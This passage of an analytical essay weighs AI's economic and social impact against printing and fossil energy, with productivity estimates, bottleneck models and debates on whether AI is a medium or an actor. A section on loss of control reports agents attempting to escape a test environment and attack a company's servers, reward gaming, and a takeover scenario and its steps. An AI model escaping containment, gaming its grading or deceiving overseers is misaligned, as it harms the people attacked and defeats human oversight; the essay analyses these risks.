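Several of his inputs are now out of date. The trials tested AI from before the end of 2023, which could not carry out a long job by itself. The 23 per cent came from a study of the cost of automating visual inspection, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen many times over. Adoption has also spread. Meyer, Sparks and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose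 from 31 to 41 per cent in the year to November 2025, although only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day.

Other economists have repeated the calculation with different inputs. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, put the exposed share of the economy at 40 per cent, compared with Acemoglu's 20. Most of the difference arises because Arnon counted tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent. The ratings behind both estimates include these tasks, but Acemoglu left them out. Arnon also assumed that AI would improve, raising the labour saving on each task from 25 to 40 per cent over the coming decades.

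Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* analysed 100,000 conversations with the company's own model, Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional and concluded that AI had saved about 80 per cent of the time. The paper estimates that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if every American firm adopted such models over ten years. This estimate leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation ends. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails.

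*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, uses one model for both low and high expectations. It gives no probabilities for its three scenarios.

| Estimate | Share of work done with AI | Labour saved on that work | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
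| Arnon | Just under 10%, rising to 15% | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Anthropic, before allowing for failures | Every task seen in the sample | About 80% | About 11% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 3.1% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 13.4% by 2030 |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by about 15 per cent a year by 2030. The method can therefore produce high or low results, and the low ones follow from assuming that people will use AI for few tasks and save little on each. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14 per cent of American work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. This figure, which they consider conservative, is already nearly a third of the share that Acemoglu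 expected after ten years, but far below the share required for the higher estimates.

None of these calculations includes new products. Arnon and Acemoglu also leave out faster research. Korinek and colleagues include it, but they estimate that it adds well under 1 per cent to productivity by 2030 because physical experiments slow research. They call this a likely lower bound because their model omits some ways AI could speed up its own development.

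### Weak links

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had stiffened in the cold. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the idea that the other parts of a system may be unable to make up for one that fails. Jones calls tasks that act as bottlenecks in this way "weak links."

A small example shows how much they matter. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and produces one unit of each. People can only partly make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, so the elasticity of substitution (θ in the oil example) is 0.5. Total output is then:

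output = 10 ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)

Here y₁ is the amount of the first task, y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. If AI makes a task free, people can have as much of it as they like, so its term in the brackets falls to zero. Making two tasks free multiplies output by 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25. More generally, making a share s of the tasks free multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − s).

This assumes that the people who used to do the free tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output rises by the same factor again.

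| Share of tasks AI makes free | θ = 0.5, displaced workers idle | θ = 0.5, displaced workers all move | θ = 0.2, displaced workers idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so by this reckoning an unlimited free supply of it would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Jones also calculates that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes as half of all inputs. The last column also gives 19 per cent for half of the tasks, so his result is consistent with tasks that are very hard to substitute.

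De Long's lower estimate is that industrialisation raised income per head eightfold. For AI to match that in this example, with θ at 0.5, it would have to make 87.5 per cent of tasks free, or about 65 per cent if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. Cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work employ 62 per cent of American workers, according to Korinek and colleagues, and labour earns about 60 per cent of income, so cognitive work is roughly 37 per cent of the economy. Making all of it free would multiply output by 1.6, or by about 2 if everyone displaced took up manual and personal-service work with the existing stock of machines. An AI that did only cognitive work would therefore fall far short of an eightfold rise, unless it also led to inventions that made the remaining work much more productive.

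Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87 per cent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines improve much faster than people do, so the gain comes from automating more and more tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

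The model projects that growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Real income can't be infinite, so the model must fail before then, but the two results show how much growth depends on automating the last few tasks.

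Optimists can accept all of this. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls much of Jones's reasoning sensible, but expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. The explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe requires AI to do most or all tasks, so they and Jones disagree more about whether and when s will approach 1 than about what would happen if it did.

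Timing matters as much as the final share of tasks affected. If AI made 90 per cent of tasks free over a century, output would rise tenfold, which is growth of 2.3 per cent a year, close to the normal American growth rate. The same rise over ten years would be growth of 26 per cent a year.

Nobody has measured θ for an economy full of AI. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but other estimates fall on both sides of 1. If θ were above 1, no task would be essential, and the bottleneck argument would fail. θ tends to rise with time as people find ways around a shortage, as oil buyers did after the 1970s. But AI can't create more land or minerals, and some tasks may stay with people by law or by preference. For example, patients may want a human nurse even when a robot could do the job.

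### Invention, application and adoption

Weak links limit what AI can add to the economy once people use it, but another argument concerns how long people will take to adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

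*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into invention, innovation (turning an invention into a useful product) and diffusion (the spread of that product through society). In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Invention can be very fast while diffusion stays slow. In safety-critical fields, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, use lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. Slides by Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption, when people start using a new tool, and adaptation, when they change how they work because of it.

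The history of the electric motor is the standard example of slow adaptation. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, and factories had several storeys to keep the shafts short. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but little else.

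The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up light single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new factories, and few owners wanted to abandon old ones that still worked. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach about half until around 1920. David credits electrification with roughly half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

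A company that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is much like a factory with one large motor. The programmers who wrote far more code but released only 30 per cent more software fit this account. AI's mathematical proofs do not refute it, because they belong to the stage of invention. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disappointing results. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was a disappointment had possibly misunderstood the thesis, since one product is weak evidence of AI's long-run path.

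This makes their view hard to test with news about models, but evidence on adoption is relevant, and adoption has so far been fast. Arnon reports that earlier workplace technologies, including personal computers and the internet, reached 40 to 50 per cent of workers by the end of their first decade. Generative AI reached 41 per cent in three years. It runs on computers and networks that people already have, so a firm can start using it without constructing a new building.

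AI can also help with its own adoption, which an electric motor could not. Much of the work of reorganising an office is rewriting old software, moving records, drafting procedures and training staff. Agents can already do some of this, and better agents could do more. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, as new factories did with motors. Nobody knows how much this will shorten the delay. Both would help least where the delay comes from clinical trials, licensing, legal liability or the need to win people's trust.

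Even slow adoption would not make AI a small transition. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Thompson (2026) stresses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they never called AI unimportant. If they are right, AI could still equal electricity or oil. Earlier technologies also brought great upheaval, as power looms did for Britain's handloom weavers. Jones adds that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its dangers, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

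Critics have written several replies, including *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that people like the original essay mainly because they would like it to be true. That may well explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence about how quickly hospitals or courts will change.

### A late stage of the computer revolution

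Carlota Perez reaches a similar conclusion by looking at a longer history. She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s: early mechanisation, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and computing. Each has lasted roughly half a century or more. In the first part of each revolution, investors pour money into the new industry and usually cause a bubble. After a crash, and often with help from governments, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and more people share in the gains. AI depends on chips, software and the internet, which supports her view that it is a late product of the computer revolution.

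Classifying AI as part of the computer revolution does not settle how large its effects will be. Engineers developed high-pressure steam engines about ninety years after Newcomen's first engine, and most of steam's contribution to British growth came after the high-pressure engines spread. If AI does the same for computing, the largest part of the computer revolution is still to come, and Perez's scheme would affect only what we call the transition. Her account is more useful for understanding the finances than for predicting the size of the effects, since current spending on data centres resembles the investment booms she describes.

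### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in the data that the economy was nearing a "singularity", a point beyond which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. He thought the most important question was whether information can easily replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If it can, growth explodes as computing gets cheaper; otherwise, other inputs become bottlenecks. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income was rising, as his theory required, but so slowly that the singularity would be about a century away, and productivity growth was slowing.

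The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates and extends these tests every month. The table shows the status of Nordhaus's six signs on 1 July 2026.

| Nordhaus's sign of a coming singularity | Stanford's reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Left out, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
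| Capital's share of income is rising | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing relative to output | Left out, because a take-off could move it either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| More productivity growth is missing from official accounts | Left out until better data are available |

Stanford researchers track twelve indicators. Two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence, and six are neutral, including growth in output, productivity and energy use. The researchers see no decisive evidence at present.

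Even the two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, provide little evidence about AI because both were rising long before ChatGPT. The tracker compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can count as evidence for a transformation. The neutral results are also less reassuring than they look, because they describe the economy up to mid-2026 and productivity would respond to AI only after firms had adopted it widely. The tracker also leaves out the ease of replacing labour, which Nordhaus thought mattered most.

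### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports the most recent large survey of experts' growth forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, the respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run.

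An extra half a percentage point a year would make the economy about 5 per cent larger after a decade. That is well above Acemoglu's estimate but far below growth of 30 per cent a year. The agreement between the groups is surprising, since one might expect people who work at AI companies to forecast much faster growth than economists.

People's direct forecasts of growth may not match their beliefs about AI. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about when AI would be able to do certain tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to their "substantial" scenario. In that scenario, GDP is 8 per cent higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI and is growing by more than 5 per cent a year. Opinions may have changed between the two surveys, or the model may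 overestimate growth. People may also find it easier to imagine a capable AI than to work out its effect on GDP.

The economists were also less certain than their median forecast suggests. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist saw a 61 per cent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The economists put the chance of rapid progress alone at about 14 per cent, and expected much faster economic growth if it happened. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture and before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace.

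## Whether AI is a medium like print or an actor in its own right

Writers disagree about whether an AI system is a medium, which carries what people have thought and written, or an actor, which makes its own choices. The answer affects how much of a transition the technology itself causes. The printing press changed Europe through what people chose to write, print and read. If AI systems take over choices like these, more of the change will be due to AI. Some writers expect AI to change who makes an economy's decisions more than it changes anything else, but growth forecasts estimate only how much the economy will produce.

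### The case for a medium

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models are a cultural technology rather than intelligent agents. Like writing, print and libraries, the models store, reorganise and pass on what people already know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

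They also compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, which summarise more information than any one person could know. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, and a café owner who has never heard of the frost buys less coffee. The price leaves out almost everything about the harvest but is still useful. A language model is likewise an incomplete but useful summary of a vast body of writing. Unlike a library catalogue, it can also rework what it summarises, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

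Such summaries can reorganise an economy and shift money from one group to another. *AI as social technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, uses the example of grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let buyers trust grain they had not inspected, which made a national market possible. But the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell all of it at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed, but they had difficulty organising against a system that looked technical.

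On this view, AI could still be a large transition. Farrell and colleagues do not know whether its effects will match those of print, markets or bureaucracies, but those technologies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The effects of such technologies also depended on other institutions that people worked to establish, such as editors, libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banking. Sahay (2026) reports in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* that Farrell doubts AI will transform society quickly, since industrial revolutions took decades.

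Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that includes new kinds of office, market and school as well as engines. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) calls this process a "Slow Singularity". Under this classification, AI is part of industrialisation, so it can't be the larger transition of the two. Like Perez's scheme, the classification doesn't settle whether AI will change more than coal did.

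### Three questions about the comparison with print

Qadri and colleagues complained that people drawing analogies seldom make clear which property they are comparing. They propose three questions for any analogy: where in human practice the technology acts, by what principle, and through what mechanism. The table summarises their answers for catalogues, encyclopedias and language models, and adds answers for the printing press.

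| Technology | Where it acts | Principle | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Copying a text | Repeat the original | Movable type |
| Library catalogue | Finding information | Point to the source | Entries that give each book's location |
| Encyclopedia | Summarising a field | Let identifiable experts judge what matters | Signed and edited articles |
| Language model | Finding and summarising | Give a statistically likely answer | Predicting the next piece of text |

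The press lowered the cost of copying a finished text, whereas a language model lowers the cost of composing a new one. The fall in book prices after Gutenberg is therefore a poor guide to AI's effects. When a model is used to find or summarize existing texts, it is closer to a catalogue or an encyclopedia.

Qadri and colleagues also distinguish built-in consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from open ones, which depend on what people and institutions do. The press's built-in consequence was that it could make thousands of identical copies. The split in the Catholic Church was an open consequence, because it also required translators and the protection of local princes. Johns's evidence that copies of one edition could differ suggests that even whether copies were identical depended partly on how printers worked.

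Qadri and colleagues consider the loss of traceable sources inherent to language models. A catalogue entry leads to a book with an author and a publisher, whereas a model blends patterns from its whole training text, so a claim from a scientific paper and one from a chat forum can appear in the same style. Readers also lose the chance to come across something useful next to what they were looking for, and they can't see which views were marginal or disputed. Letting the model look up documents before it answers helps only partly, because the user still reads the model's reworking of them.

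Farrell and Shalizi point out that someone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an answer back to individual sources. Shalizi (2026) gives an example in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* that leads to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Ordinary users don't have this access, partly because companies choose not to publish their training data. Qadri and colleagues accept that the line between consequences built into the technology and those left open is contestable. The more of AI's consequences are open, the harder it is to predict the eventual size of the transition from the technology alone.

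### The case for an actor

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI differs from every earlier information technology because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. A printing press needed a printer to choose which books to print, but in Harari's view AI can do both jobs. One of his main examples is Myanmar, where in 2016 and 2017 Facebook's recommendation algorithms spread posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Facebook had set the algorithms the goal of keeping people engaged, and they promoted outrage because it kept people on the site. Calling the algorithms actors should not excuse the managers who chose that goal and left the system running.

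Some AI safety researchers expect AI to go much further and act against people's wishes. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that a machine far more intelligent than humans would not be people's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, describes how this might happen. Companies set off an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, while rivalry between the United States and China discourages caution. The AI learns to predict and manipulate people and escapes their control. In the worse of two endings, robots spread through the solar system, and the only humanlike creatures left have been bred to approve of everything the AI does.

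Earlier transitions moved power between groups of people. Printing weakened the Church's hold on religious ideas, and industrialisation reduced landowners' share of income. If AI systems made the important decisions, power would move away from people altogether, which is why Harari and these researchers think the transition could be larger than any before it.

This could also happen without any AI disobeying. Shortly before he joined the White House, Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, predicted that chief executives would give orders to thousands or even millions of agents at once. Orders now become distorted as they pass down through layers of managers. Farrell and Shalizi reply that a bureaucracy does much more than carry out orders. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to balance military against civilian needs, which no calculation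 could settle because the two had no common unit. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would make such decisions better, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep making them, since officials have no objectively right answer either.

*Closer to Language than Steam* contains two equations that help to show what separates a medium from an actor. It first describes the output of mental work as:

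output = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

In this equation, output is a constant, A, multiplied by people's mental capacity (C), the knowledge available to them (K) and the effort they put in (E), each raised to an exponent. The exponents add up to 1. Printing increased K, whereas AI multiplies C and E. If each exponent is one-third, doubling K raises output by 26 per cent, and doubling both C and E raises it by 59 per cent. But because AI only amplifies human thought in this equation, output is zero if people make no effort, however good the AI is.

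The second equation adds the output of people's tasks to the output of AI's tasks, so AI keeps producing when people stop. The paper uses both equations without discussing this difference, and it has no data to show which describes the economy better. The argument that AI will be a larger transition because it can automate invention requires something like the second equation.

### What the discoveries of 2026 show

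The *Science* article lists abilities that people have and large models lack: acting on a changing world, building new models of it, revising those models as evidence comes in, and setting themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from it. They argued that large models invent facts because the models have no conception of truth and falsity.

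Agents have since weakened part of this contrast. An agent that writes a proof in Lean can check whether the proof works and try again if it fails, so it can reach a true result even if its underlying model has no conception of truth. A system that only passed on what people already knew could not have produced the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture.

*AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell, 2026), which first appeared in *The Economist* in October, compares AI to the singers of epic poems whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could not read, and they composed each performance of thousands of lines afresh from stock phrases, characters and scenes instead of memorising it. An agent likewise combines mathematical ideas that people have written down in widely separated places, and tests the combinations. OpenAI's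 agents had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and the essay quotes the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who described them as "wrappers" around the accumulated knowledge of mathematics.

This account of how agents find proofs is plausible, but we can infer little from it about how much they can discover. Shalizi and Farrell write that a brilliant human mathematician also reaches new ideas by assembling other people's insights. If recombination is enough to solve Navier–Stokes, it may be enough for much of science. Sahay's summary of the interview contrasts this recombination with "open-ended discovery", but no result could count against the claim without a test that separates the two. The *Science* article suggests one by predicting that large models will be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. Researchers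 could give agents problems for which the existing literature is little help and see whether their success rate falls sharply.

People had a large part in many of the results. A mathematician posed the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, accuses OpenAI of overtaking an outside mathematician who already had an approach to the Navier–Stokes problem by spending millions of dollars on computing in a few days. OpenAI describes the episode differently. No AI decided for itself that either problem was worth solving. This is evidence against full independence, but an AI can still make many decisions while working towards a goal set by people, as an employee does for a manager. Harari's argument requires only that people delegate enough decisions to AI.

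The mathematician Benjamin Collas argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only a residue. By that standard, AI has achieved less than the list of solved problems suggests. But an engineer can use a theorem that nobody understands, so the standard is better for judging how much AI helps mathematicians than how much it changes the world.

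The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a third position, that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, she takes a warning from Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from his questioners. Experiments that vary how much help people give an AI agent would show how much of its success depends on similar cues.

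James Evans, one of Farrell's co-authors on the *Science* article, has since moved closer to the view of AI as an actor. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, to interact with eight billion people, and they call the agents minds. All three belong to a research team at Google. They still reject the idea of a single superhuman machine, because they think intelligence has always grown through social organisation. For example, a Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system was more capable than he was.

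Evans and colleagues cite an experiment on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose intermediate steps resemble a debate between several people. The experimenters deliberately strengthened this debate and found that it helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Models also become more conversational when developers reward them only for correct answers. If Evans and colleagues are right, AI is both a compressed record of human culture and a population of actors. They expect people to remain "in the loop", but a trillion agents would be 125 for every person alive, far too many for people to check in detail. They propose that AI systems check one another within institutions, as when a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

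### Loss of control as a measure of size

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he fears models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

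These warnings about safety also imply a claim about the size of the transition. Muehlhauser's charts would record some takeovers badly. Human extinction would end all six lines, but if an AI ran a prosperous world in which people had no say, health, income and energy capture could all keep rising while only the line for democracy fell. A ranking of transitions therefore has to count human control separately. It also has to distinguish how large a transition could be from how large it is likely to be. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 20 per cent still thinks people are four times as likely to stay in charge, in which case the size of the transition depends on the other arguments.

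AI agents have already done things that nobody wanted. In 2026, OpenAI agents playing the part of hackers tried to break out of their test environment and attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent apparently stopped when it recognised what it was taking part in, then rejoined after another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell explain this as role play, since a model trained on all kinds of stories can slip from one role into another. They may be right, but an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacker is playing a part. Their explanation is more reassuring about the long run, because an agent that changes course after a single message seems unlikely to pursue a secret plan for years, though the same trait makes agents harder to predict.

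To go from misbehaving to taking over, an AI would have to keep to an aim that people did not share, hide it, obtain computers and electricity, and defeat the people who tried to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would be enough. They argue that better design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They also think that extra computing power helps far less in forecasting than in chess, which would limit an AI's ability to outmanoeuvre people. Their argument is most convincing for chip factories and power stations, which still need human workers, and less so where companies and armies themselves give AI agents access to money or weapons.

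Farrell, who is more dismissive, wrote in September that misleading metaphors were driving much of the debate about extinction, and that AI is best understood as another shock in the long industrial revolution. His criticism may be fair to some of the commentary, but it doesn't address Christiano's worry about what training rewards.

History gives the sceptics some support. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) finds no past event that permanently escaped human governance. Institutions eventually absorbed the effects of writing, printing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons. His list also includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. That example undermines the reassurance, because European states absorbed the shock but the Aztec and Inca empires were conquered and much of their population died. People also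 ran the surviving institutions in every case on the list, so the record can't show what would happen if AI ran them.

Makrehchi accepts that AI might be different and proposes ways to test whether it is. One sign of a break with the past would be AI that substantially improves its own training without human oversight. AI now does a growing share of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision, which is a step in that direction, but people still supervise it.

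## Print, fossil energy and AI side by side

Printing, coal and oil differed in how fast they spread, how cheap they became and whom they hurt, so comparing AI with each separately is useful. "Gap" in the table marks a point with no comparable figure.

| | Printing press | Coal and steam | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost per unit | Books: two-thirds in 50 years | A steam horsepower: four-fifths from 1800 to 1910, not adjusted for inflation | Gap: crude prices swing up and down | A fixed test score: about 40-fold a year |
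| Time to wide use | Presses in 205 cities within 50 years | About 60 years from Watt's patent to nearly half of British power from steam, water and wind | About a century to overtake coal | Under 4 years from ChatGPT to a billion weekly users |
| Lag to peak measured effect | 50 to 150 years, in the growth of cities | 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent | Gap | Not yet known |
| Share of activity reached | Books: 0.11% of English income in the 1550s | Coal: 92% of energy in England and Wales in the 1850s | Nearly two-fifths of world energy in 2000 | 5.7% of American working hours in August 2025 |
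| Speeds its own improvement | Barely: methods changed little for three centuries | Somewhat: engines drained coal mines | Somewhat: oil powers drilling rigs and tankers | Yes, inside AI companies: perhaps twice the old pace at Anthropic |
| Main harms | Propaganda, religious conflict | Smoke, ruined trades, carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide, dependence on exporters | Fewer jobs for beginners, break-ins by agents, possible loss of control |
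| How far people can undo it | Rulers could limit printing but not reunite the Church | Engines are replaceable, but the carbon stays in the air | As for coal | Large systems could be shut down, but downloaded models can't be recalled |

Some rows use different units for each technology. The shares of activity are shares of spending, energy and working time, so 92 per cent for coal and 5.7 per cent for AI measure different things. The figure of 205 cities counts places where people could print, not how many people read, and most Europeans in 1500 could not read.

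AI differs most from printing and fossil energy in how fast its cost has fallen. Book prices fell by about 2 per cent a year between 1450 and 1500, and a steam horsepower became about 1.5 per cent cheaper each year during the nineteenth century. A 40-fold fall in the price of AI in one year is a drop of 97.5 per cent. Energy use has also fallen much faster for AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for one AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, whereas the coal needed for one horsepower halved about every fifty years.

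However, a product can stay expensive even when one of its components becomes cheap. Printers still had to buy paper, and work done with AI still has to be checked, tested and approved. The cost of those steps has fallen much more slowly than the price of a token.

The last row depends on what "undo" means. People replaced steam engines with diesel and electric motors without undoing industrialisation. Giving up fossil energy would be far harder, since billions of people eat food grown with fertiliser that factories make from gas and coal. For now, AI is easier to give up than fossil energy, because most organisations still employ people who know how to work without it. Giving it up will become harder if firms stop training beginners.

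### Two benchmarks of different size

AI would need to have a much larger effect to surpass fossil energy than to surpass print, at least on income, health and energy use. In Muehlhauser's charts, these measures hardly change during the first 350 years of printing and then rise steeply.

Income per head may understate technological progress in earlier centuries, because better technology then mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. De Long allows for this in *The False Calm Before Steam* by calculating an index of the world's technology as average income multiplied by the square root of population. He calls the results guesses.

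| Period | Growth of the index per year | Index multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | 1.5 |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | 1.5 |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | 1.4 |
| 1870–2024 | 2.1% | 27 |

Growth tripled after 1500. If printing caused the whole acceleration, the index was about a third higher in 1770 than it would have been without print. Ocean trade and crops from the Americas surely contributed too, so a third is a generous estimate. At the growth rate since 1870, the index rises by a third in about 14 years.

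From 1770 to 2024 the index rose 38-fold. Coal and oil cannot be credited with all of that growth, which was fastest after 1870, when electricity and industrial chemistry were also arriving. But even a low estimate of fossil energy's part is far above a third. In Stern and Kander's simulation of Sweden, growth in the quantity of energy alone made income per head about 2.4 times as high by 2000 as it would otherwise have been.

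AI could therefore be a larger transition than print but a smaller one than fossil energy. In the example of weak links, making all cognitive work free multiplied output by between 1.6 and 2, which is well above the generous estimate for print and below the low estimate for fossil energy. The three figures come from different methods and measure slightly different things, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between the print and fossil energy estimates is too wide for these differences to account for.

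The order could be different for religion, politics or science, where printing's effects are easiest to see. De Long admits he has found no defensible way to put even a rough value on culture, new luxuries or technologies of domination. Someone who says AI will matter more than the printing press may be thinking of how people learn and whom they believe, and the size of AI's effect on GDP would not settle that claim.

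### Whether information, energy and intelligence came in that order

The sequence of information, then energy, then intelligence leaves out most of history. *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?* (López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente, 2024) gives a longer sequence that runs from fire through farming, the wheel, writing, the printing press, steam, electricity and computers, with transformative AI as a possible later point. Fire is a source of energy and writing stores information, so energy and information technologies alternate from the beginning. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente call their order debatable, since they placed each technology by when people exploited it rather than when they discovered it.

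The stages also overlapped. English households were burning a lot of coal before most of the country could read. In 1814 *The Times* of London began printing on a steam-driven press, which produced about 1,100 sheets an hour, several times as many as a hand press. Coal thus contributed a good deal to the rise of cheap newspapers for a mass public.

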